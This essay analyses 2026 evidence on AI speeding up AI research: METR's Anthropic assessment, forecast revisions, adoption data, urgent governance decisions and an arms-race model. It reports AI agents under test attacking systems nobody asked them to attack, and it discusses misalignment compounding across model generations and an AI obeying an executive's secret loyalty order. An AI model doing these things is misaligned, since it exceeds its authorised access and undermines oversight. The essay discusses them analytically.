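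The difference between 1.7 and 1.3 matters for judging earlier forecasts. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Most outside forecasters were badly wrong if the true figure is 1.7, but Greenblatt was about right if it is 1.3.

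Outsiders cannot settle this from the published report. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public graph is therefore only part of METR's case, and readers cannot check the rest.

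That trust has some basis. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's interests were also mixed. It was about to go public, which made rapid progress attractive, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

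Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which is the one outsiders would most like to check because economists disagree about whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stall the loop.

The result also has consequences under Anthropic's own safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),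 METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Could something else explain the steeper trend?

In 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast as before. Companies were then introducing reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), in a comment written after METR's report, points out that this change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale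 reasoning training a year later. On this account, each company's pace has doubled once and is not continuing to accelerate.

This explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration better than it explains the present pace that METR describes. METR already allows for other causes in late 2025, and its figure of 80 per cent refers to the pace in autumn 2026. But its reasons for that figure are redacted, so the rival explanation cannot yet be ruled out. If a single change of training method caused the acceleration, scores in 2027 should keep rising at the new, steady rate, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, the rate itself should keep rising as the models get better.

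Part of the rise may also have been a jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but its argument does not exclude a jump combined with a change of slope. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but thinks the scores of unreleased models make this view untenable. Much of the case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on a few models that outsiders have not been able to test.

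### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Each step in Cotra's estimate, from doubled progress to a tenfold boost to labour, depends on an assumption:

1. METR's central figures are right, and AI is the main cause of the acceleration.
2. All the extra progress comes from better algorithms. Cotra first suggests that these are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is right if software normally supplies between two thirds and a half of progress. She then widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
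3. Labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, which gives a boost to labour of 4 to 9 times.
4. Companies go on hiring people at roughly the old rate, so AI alone has to make up for the faster loss of easy ideas. This brings today's figure to perhaps 10.

The third assumption affects the result most. If labour had a weight of two thirds instead of a half, step 3 would give about 3 to 5 times, and if it had a weight of one third, 8 to 27 times. With an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, which caps the gain from extra labour at four times, step 3 would give about 6 to 42 times. The first assumption matters too. If AI is speeding up overall progress by only 1.3 times, steps 2 and 3 together give a boost of 2.1 to 2.6 times.

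A tenfold boost to labour sounds large enough to begin an explosion, but it has only doubled the pace of progress, which implies that adding labour now has a weak effect. For AI to make overall progress four times as fast as it used to be, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast. That would take a labour boost of 30 to 49 times, even before allowing for the easy ideas running out. Cotra expects the boost to keep growing as models improve, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on AI soon supplying boosts of that size, and METR's public data provide no direct evidence on whether it will.

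Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees informally report, which is a boost of about 12 times from internal models. This agreement is less reassuring because such reports are unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

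People also report larger gains in speed than in useful output. In a survey on AI use at work, published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical participant thought AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Measures of code can also overstate useful output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the earlier level, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

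Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "productivity". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an Anthropic figure of 4 times with a stricter test. AI provides a fourfold boost of the kind Cotra's calculation needs if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving it all up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached that level. The evidence up to the summer is therefore consistent with a boost of around two times. For Cotra to be right about the autumn, the boost must have grown several times over in a few months.

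### What OpenAI's figures add

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as capable. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as much as measures such as the amount of code its staff write.

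In November the company released more data in a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools by about 900 per cent since July, and the amount of code each contributor changed had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that these data should make people doubt METR's conclusion.

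A shortage of chips would produce this pattern. If researchers already use all the computing power they have, faster coding does not let them run more experiments. But they might also be running larger or better-chosen experiments, in which case a flat count would hide real progress. The data do not distinguish between these cases, though they do make it harder to infer a doubling of progress from growth in code or in the use of agents, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

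The same OpenAI data, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show how uneven the agents are. Without human help, they finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). These results are compatible with OpenAI's claim about tasks lasting several days, because that claim is about agents working under human direction. An agent that fails half the time can still save a great deal of work if a person catches its mistakes and restarts failed attempts, but it cannot yet run a project on its own.

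### Papers that expert reviewers rejected

The sharpest contrast with METR's result comes from CRUX, a series of evaluations by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for treating AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. In CRUX, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. At first sight, these rejections are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI could be doubling the pace of research at a leading company.

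One way to reconcile the findings is to separate assistance from autonomy. Suppose a research project has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If one unnoticed error spoils the project, the agent working alone will succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). A researcher who checks each step would have to repair one in twenty on average, and might finish the project many times faster than without the agent. The agent would therefore fail most evaluations of its complete papers even if it made the team much more productive. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that this might soon change.

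The two studies also concern different kinds of task. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a program or answer key can check. Writing a good research paper requires choosing a question worth answering, finding convincing evidence and knowing which objections matter, and only experienced people can judge whether the result is good. Developers can train models on millions of checkable problems, but feedback from expert reviewers is slow and expensive, so AI could plausibly improve much faster at checkable tasks. Much of AI research is checkable too, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. Companies might therefore gain more from AI than academic researchers do.

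A rejection also gives little information about a paper's quality. Leading conferences reject most papers written by people, and a rejection does not show whether a paper narrowly missed the standard or was worthless. It would be more useful to give successive generations of models the same assignment and have reviewers judge the papers without knowing which came from AI. If quality rose steadily, the rejections would show only how good the models were at one point in 2026, but if it stayed flat while benchmark scores rose sharply, they would be strong evidence that the models lack something important.

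CRUX is more relevant than METR's index to when AI could replace researchers altogether. A company whose AI excelled at well-specified tasks would still need human researchers if the AI couldn't decide which tasks to specify. Forecasters call the ability to choose promising directions and experiments "research taste". In the central case of the AI Futures Project's most aggressive calculation, AI already matches a median researcher's taste in September 2026. Experts' consistent rejection of AI-written papers casts some doubt on that, although a system could be good at choosing the next experiment and poor at writing a paper about it.

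Better benchmarks may not close the gap soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic's models also now get close to full marks on more and more of its internal benchmarks. When every model does well on a test, the test can no longer show which is better, so trends based on such tests become less reliable as the stakes rise.

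### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in September 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The authors chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates, by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Readers often misread the scenario as a prediction that the authors thought more likely than not.

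In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. They moved their dates earlier in April 2026 and again in August. Even then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50 per cent chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

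METR's report came out on 5 November and contradicted the assumption behind the later dates, because it suggested a large speed-up well before full automation. Five days later, all the authors of the group's new update forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. They had used several methods:

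| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the boost to labour that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
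| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement in the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, or both. If the true speed-up from AI is 1.3 times, or if Anthropic's trend changed because it adopted reasoning training late, several of the estimates would move later together. Lifland and colleagues point out biases in both directions. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the second row too early. Several of the methods also leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause, which would tend to make their estimates too late.

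The last row needs particular caution because it comes from the model's most extreme runs. The forecasters ran their model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's finding, which the model had given a chance of less than 4 per cent. A result this unlikely may mean that the world is at the fast end of what the model allows, or that the model describes the process wrongly, in which case filtering the runs does not help. The forecasters looked for such an error but could not reach a strong conclusion. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, its dates moved later, because fewer of the remaining runs had very rapid growth.

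Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up of 1.7 times puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress could still be behind the scenario on other measures, because this calculation concerns a single quantity in late 2026, whereas the group's February figure of 65 per cent combined many kinds of prediction about 2025.

People outside the group have reached similar dates. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His calculation is much the same as the one in the table's third row, so it adds little independent support. OpenAI has its own data, but its target of March 2028 partly reflects ambition.

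### How well have people forecast AI before?

Researchers have made confident predictions of machine intelligence since the field began, and some were far too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later.

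Other forecasts predicted progress much too late. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a set of difficult competition problems. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the best model reached 50 per cent, which they had not expected until 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the field gave it about 9 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

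The forecasts that predicted too early a date were about whole occupations, while those that predicted too late a date were about exams with definite answers. A handful of well-known cases cannot establish a rule, since people remember the most striking errors. But the pattern resembles the gap between METR's index and the CRUX papers. It also makes the arrival of SAR hard to predict, because replacing a company's researchers means replacing a whole occupation, but an unusually large part of that occupation consists of problems whose answers a computer can check.

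Surveys of AI researchers avoid the bias of picking memorable individuals. The largest, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Taken together, they gave even odds that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was thirteen years sooner than the 2060 estimate from a similar survey only a year earlier. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the respondents gave even odds by 2116. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They did give a 10 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2027.

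In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. His middle date is close to the forecasts of people who have seen today's systems, but decades earlier than the middle dates in the large surveys of 2022 and 2023. Legg's record deserves some weight, but not too much, because many people made predictions in 2011 and the ones that still look good attract attention. His middle date also has not arrived yet, and since he spread his estimate over several decades, human-level AI in 2035 would not prove him wrong.

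The AI Futures Project moved its dates later when progress was slower than it expected and earlier when METR reported a surprising result. Some people have mocked these revisions as admissions that nobody knows anything, but a forecaster who never revised would be ignoring evidence. A more serious complaint would be that the revisions were predictable. If forecasters use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will move the date earlier or later. The group's revisions in April, August and November 2026 all moved the dates earlier, which might mean that it reacted too slowly to each piece of news. This is weak evidence, because three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

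Within a year, a group that studies the question full time moved its dates later by years and then earlier by years, the last time largely because of one report about one company. The next such report could move its forecast as far again in either direction. Revisions this large are a reason to doubt any precise date, but not to expect a later one.

Simon's prediction took twenty years to fail, and Legg's allows for dates as late as 2050. The forecast of November 2026 can be tested much sooner. If Anthropic's scores are still rising at the same rate in the summer of 2027, and its researchers are still choosing most of the experiments, the forecasters will have to move their dates again well before the end of that year.

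## Does fast AI progress mean that society must decide fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument about deadlines is that AI could improve very quickly and still take decades to transform society. The argument does not depend on the poor papers that AI agents wrote for CRUX. If it is right, most decisions about AI have later deadlines than forecasts of AI's abilities suggest, and ordinary institutions have time to make them.

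### From invention to institutional change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI affects society through a series of stages, as electricity and the internet did. It counts all three as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), lists four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Next, people learn when to use the products and when to distrust them. Finally, organisations, laws and professional norms change to suit the new way of working. The largest effects come only after the slowest of these stages.

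A model can do well on a test long before a product built on it does a job well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam but that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. *Prospect* magazine reports that Narayanan and a collaborator studied hospitals' trials of AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that these systems often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn from rare events, such as a box falling off a lorry ahead.

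Institutions can take even longer to adapt. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they reorganised their factories around it. Air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of keeping it have become obvious.

### How quickly are people adopting AI?

According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults use generative AI, but only in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Averaged over the workforce, that is 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done in each hour they use AI. Better models alone would not raise the total gain much, because even if AI did all the assisted work instantly, it would free at most 84 minutes a week until people used it for more of their work.

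According to the guide, almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users tried them on any given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people change how they live and work to use it. Deployment is now almost instant, so people constantly have to decide whether to use something new. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes AI seem to be spreading faster than it is.

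Other researchers think AI is spreading at record speed. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* used national surveys to estimate that 45 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, and found that it had entered workplaces faster than the personal computer did. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most earlier technologies.

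These findings are compatible with Narayanan's because they mostly measure how many people use AI. That number was unusually large, but most of those people used it only a little. In the late 2024 survey, only 10 per cent of workers used generative AI every workday. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that three quarters of people who used it for work spent an hour or less with it on the days they used it.

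The figures are old for a fast-moving technology. They also measure the time people spend with AI, which is less informative once someone can spend five minutes giving an agent a task that runs all night. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence on adoption and productivity fits two explanations. Firms may be integrating AI slowly, or they may be at the start of a productivity "J-curve", in which they reorganise for some time before output rises. People who expect rapid change add that much more capable AI could solve its own deployment problems, for example by learning each firm's methods on the job, and data about chatbots cannot rule that out.

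### What changed in the 2026 version

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in capabilities will.

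Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views more on AI that does AI research. In the 2025 guide, they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but admitted in a note that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In the 2026 essay, they take the possibility seriously enough to plan regular tests that would give early warning. By the standard in that note, METR's finding that AI had probably sped up progress at Anthropic counts somewhat against their thesis, though Anthropic was still a long way from fully automated research.

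Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics both make the mistake of treating superintelligence as all-powerful. Many executives predict that a century of progress will fit into a few years, as if superintelligence would overcome every organisational and legal obstacle. The critics therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down and pay little attention to other defences. In the paper's example from medicine, some people promise that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Both sides tend not to ask the more useful question of how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

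The complaint is a fair criticism of some people in the industry. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, describes telling an AI company employee that regulation and clinical trials would hold back medicine. The employee replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". The complaint is less fair as a criticism of Amodei, who notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process and suggests that regulators prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some tests. Anthropic also acknowledges that even AI that builds its own successors could not learn what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows.

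The employee does identify a real disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, laws and institutions will slow AI much less than the two expect, because AI can persuade people to abandon them.

### Dangers that need no customers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can worry less about how fast companies develop AI. They argue that risks arise when someone deploys a system, so there are many chances to intervene after it is developed. Narayanan also warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments and make society less resilient.

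This reasoning works well for a bad sepsis predictor, which harms nobody until a hospital relies on it, but much less well for a very capable AI that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Before the company sells it to anyone, that AI could act on the internet, be stolen, or affect how the company trains its successor. Amodei cites incidents in 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI, and less severely at other companies including Anthropic, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but it didn't depend on wide adoption.

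AI companies can also get through the slow stages unusually quickly. *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's driverless cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. The cars took about twenty years of work because each step needs careful field trials. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. AI research falls somewhere between the two, because computers can check many of its results but large experiments are slow.

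Adoption can be quick when the users build the tool and don't have to satisfy a regulator. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic then found that its staff could not review code as fast as Claude produced it, the kind of human bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. It has since given some of the reviewing to Claude. Automated review catches bugs that people miss, but a company that relied on it alone would lose the human reviewers who slow the work down but might notice something wrong with the AI.

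Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that people can control an AI without first aligning it perfectly. Many limits on what an AI can do are outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving itself. For example, a company can restrict its agents' access to the internet, and other organisations can secure their own networks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences, with far more effort to make society resilient.

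That answer still leaves a deadline, because someone has to build the defences before the AI can get past them. Defences also spread slowly, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. In its first weeks of use in a security project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and patching them soon became harder than finding them. Patching a system may require changes in both law and working habits, and attackers don't have to wait for either. Even someone who accepts the rest of the normal-technology argument therefore has a reason to begin some work early, because institutions are slow.

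### Which decisions come first?

Each decision has its own window, and a decision is urgent when a serious mistake could happen soon and people could not correct it afterwards.

| Decision | Example | When it has to be made |
|---|---|---|
| What a company trains into the AI that will build the next one | Whether the AI reports its own errors even when that lowers its score | Before the company relies on it for that research, which has partly begun |
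| Whom the AI obeys | Whether one executive can give it secret orders | Before it does important work |
| Security of model weights | Who can copy the files | Before there is a model dangerous enough to be worth stealing |
| Release rules | A required test for help with biological weapons | Before a company releases a model with that ability |
| Labour policy | Insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work | Over several years, as firms adopt AI |
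| Final value specification | How much animal welfare should count against human welfare | Before an AI acts on a fixed answer that nobody can change |

Training choices could become locked in when an AI helps build its successor. The AI may write code, produce training data and grade answers, and it could pass on a fault through any of these. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood. A company that can detect the fault can return to an earlier model and train again. In practice, it loses that option when it can no longer tell which models are sound, perhaps because a faulty model also produced its tools for checking them. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* (2026), the political scientist Rob Reich notes that there is no mature science for explaining how the leading models behave. A company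 might therefore lose the ability to identify sound models without noticing.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. For the sake of argument, he assumes that self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Six waits of that length would add 12 to 18 months. Either delay helps only if the company uses the time to look for faults and acts on what it finds.

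Theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces, is harder to reverse. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, and its developer cannot get every copy back. A thief still needs enough chips to run it, and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but the thief may be able to train away its safeguards. Amodei proposes strong security standards, regular test break-ins and cooperation with governments against the most capable attackers. The public can debate who should pay for this, but companies can secure their models without waiting for agreement about ultimate values.

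A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but publishing the weights is as permanent as having them stolen. Amodei would have outside experts test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block or reverse a release. He bases this approach on the regulation of aircraft. Unlike an aircraft, however, an AI may be dangerous while it is still inside the laboratory, and a rule that applies only at release would then come too late. The principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November add evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on AI self-improvement.

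A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, takes Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that laws against catastrophic AI would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity or computers. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for machines that do not exist, but a much weaker objection to testing a finished model for abilities it may already have, especially since a legislature can amend the tests as it learns more.

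Labour policy can follow events more closely, because AI mostly affects jobs when firms adopt it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only modest effects on employment and productivity in official data, probably because firms need time to reorganise and invest. Governments could start with the measures Amodei lists, such as wage insurance and tax incentives to keep staff, and adjust them as the evidence changes. Delay would still hurt people who lose their jobs in the meantime. Labour policy could also eventually become hard to change. Amodei fears an economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality, and the people who gained most might have enough political influence to keep it that way.

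### Do final values belong in the urgent group?

Specifying an AI's final values could become urgent in the same way as training choices. Suppose a company gives an AI a fixed set of values and lets it build its successors, which inherit those values and become too capable for anyone to correct. The original values might then last indefinitely, so they would have to be right before the company handed the research over to the AI.

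The company can avoid this deadline by building AI that lets people change its values later, provided that later models also allow this. Ensuring that they do is an urgent technical problem. The moral question of how much animal welfare should count is not urgent in the same way, and scheduling a training run for next month does not make it easier to answer.

A developer cannot avoid giving a chatbot some values. When someone asks about abortion or euthanasia, the chatbot has to respond in some way, and even a refusal reflects a judgement about what it should do. These working values deserve public scrutiny now because they affect many people, who may get used to them. But a company can revise them in its next model, so they are a poor reason to rush a final specification, which is meant to be permanent.

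Leaving values open makes it more important to settle whom the AI obeys. An AI that accepts correction has to accept it from somebody, and the company must decide who that is before it puts the AI to work. For example, an AI might be preparing training data for its successor when the chief executive secretly orders it to make the successor loyal to the chief executive personally. The company has to decide in advance whether the AI should comply, refuse or tell the board, and it can do so without a theory of what is ultimately good.

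Governments face the same question. Amodei worries that an army of autonomous drones might carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. He proposes that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders and legislation as well as senior human overseers. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Obedient AI could remove that check unless its developers decide beforehand which orders it must reject.

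The choice of who controls a powerful AI could become hard to reverse, because whoever controls it could use it to stay in control. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be for that, so waiting for evidence is risky. An AI company could reduce the danger within weeks by requiring two people to approve any order that affects the next model's training, and by letting outside evaluators read the record of those orders.

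## Does competition between companies and states leave no time to deliberate?

A company that adds such checks, or waits before using a new model in its research, may fall behind a rival that does neither. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how much such a race reduces caution.

### A race in which cutting corners helps

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Three other quantities determine what happens:

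- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ (mu). When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution that a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

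Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

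Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so this raises its expected payoff by ε × se/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

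With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Their formulas give these results for other cases:

| Case | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
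| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of only 0.3, because any more would let a reckless rival overtake it. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities can't adjust their caution to a narrow lead in this way.

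Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams differ in their enmity, have only vague knowledge of each other and adjust as they go. Commenters on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page add that the model has no regulator, and that safety work may help a team to build AI that functions well, in which case some precautions would not set the team back in the race.

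The model also leaves out agreements between teams, so information only helps them to compete. This matters for the result about knowledge, because real governments would need information about each other's projects to check that both were keeping to a limit. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### How many months does a lead buy?

The model doesn't include time, but its leader uses an advantage much as a real developer could use a lead in months. A developer can spend up to the length of its lead on testing, security or waiting for a law, and still finish first. Theft and copying shorten that lead. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and steals an AI model that the leader finished two months ago. If the rival has the chips to use it, the leader now has about two months to spend instead of seven.

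In early 2026, Epoch AI compared the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same scores on its Capabilities Index. It estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The comparison excludes models that companies haven't released, and it may overstate the capabilities of models tuned to benchmarks.

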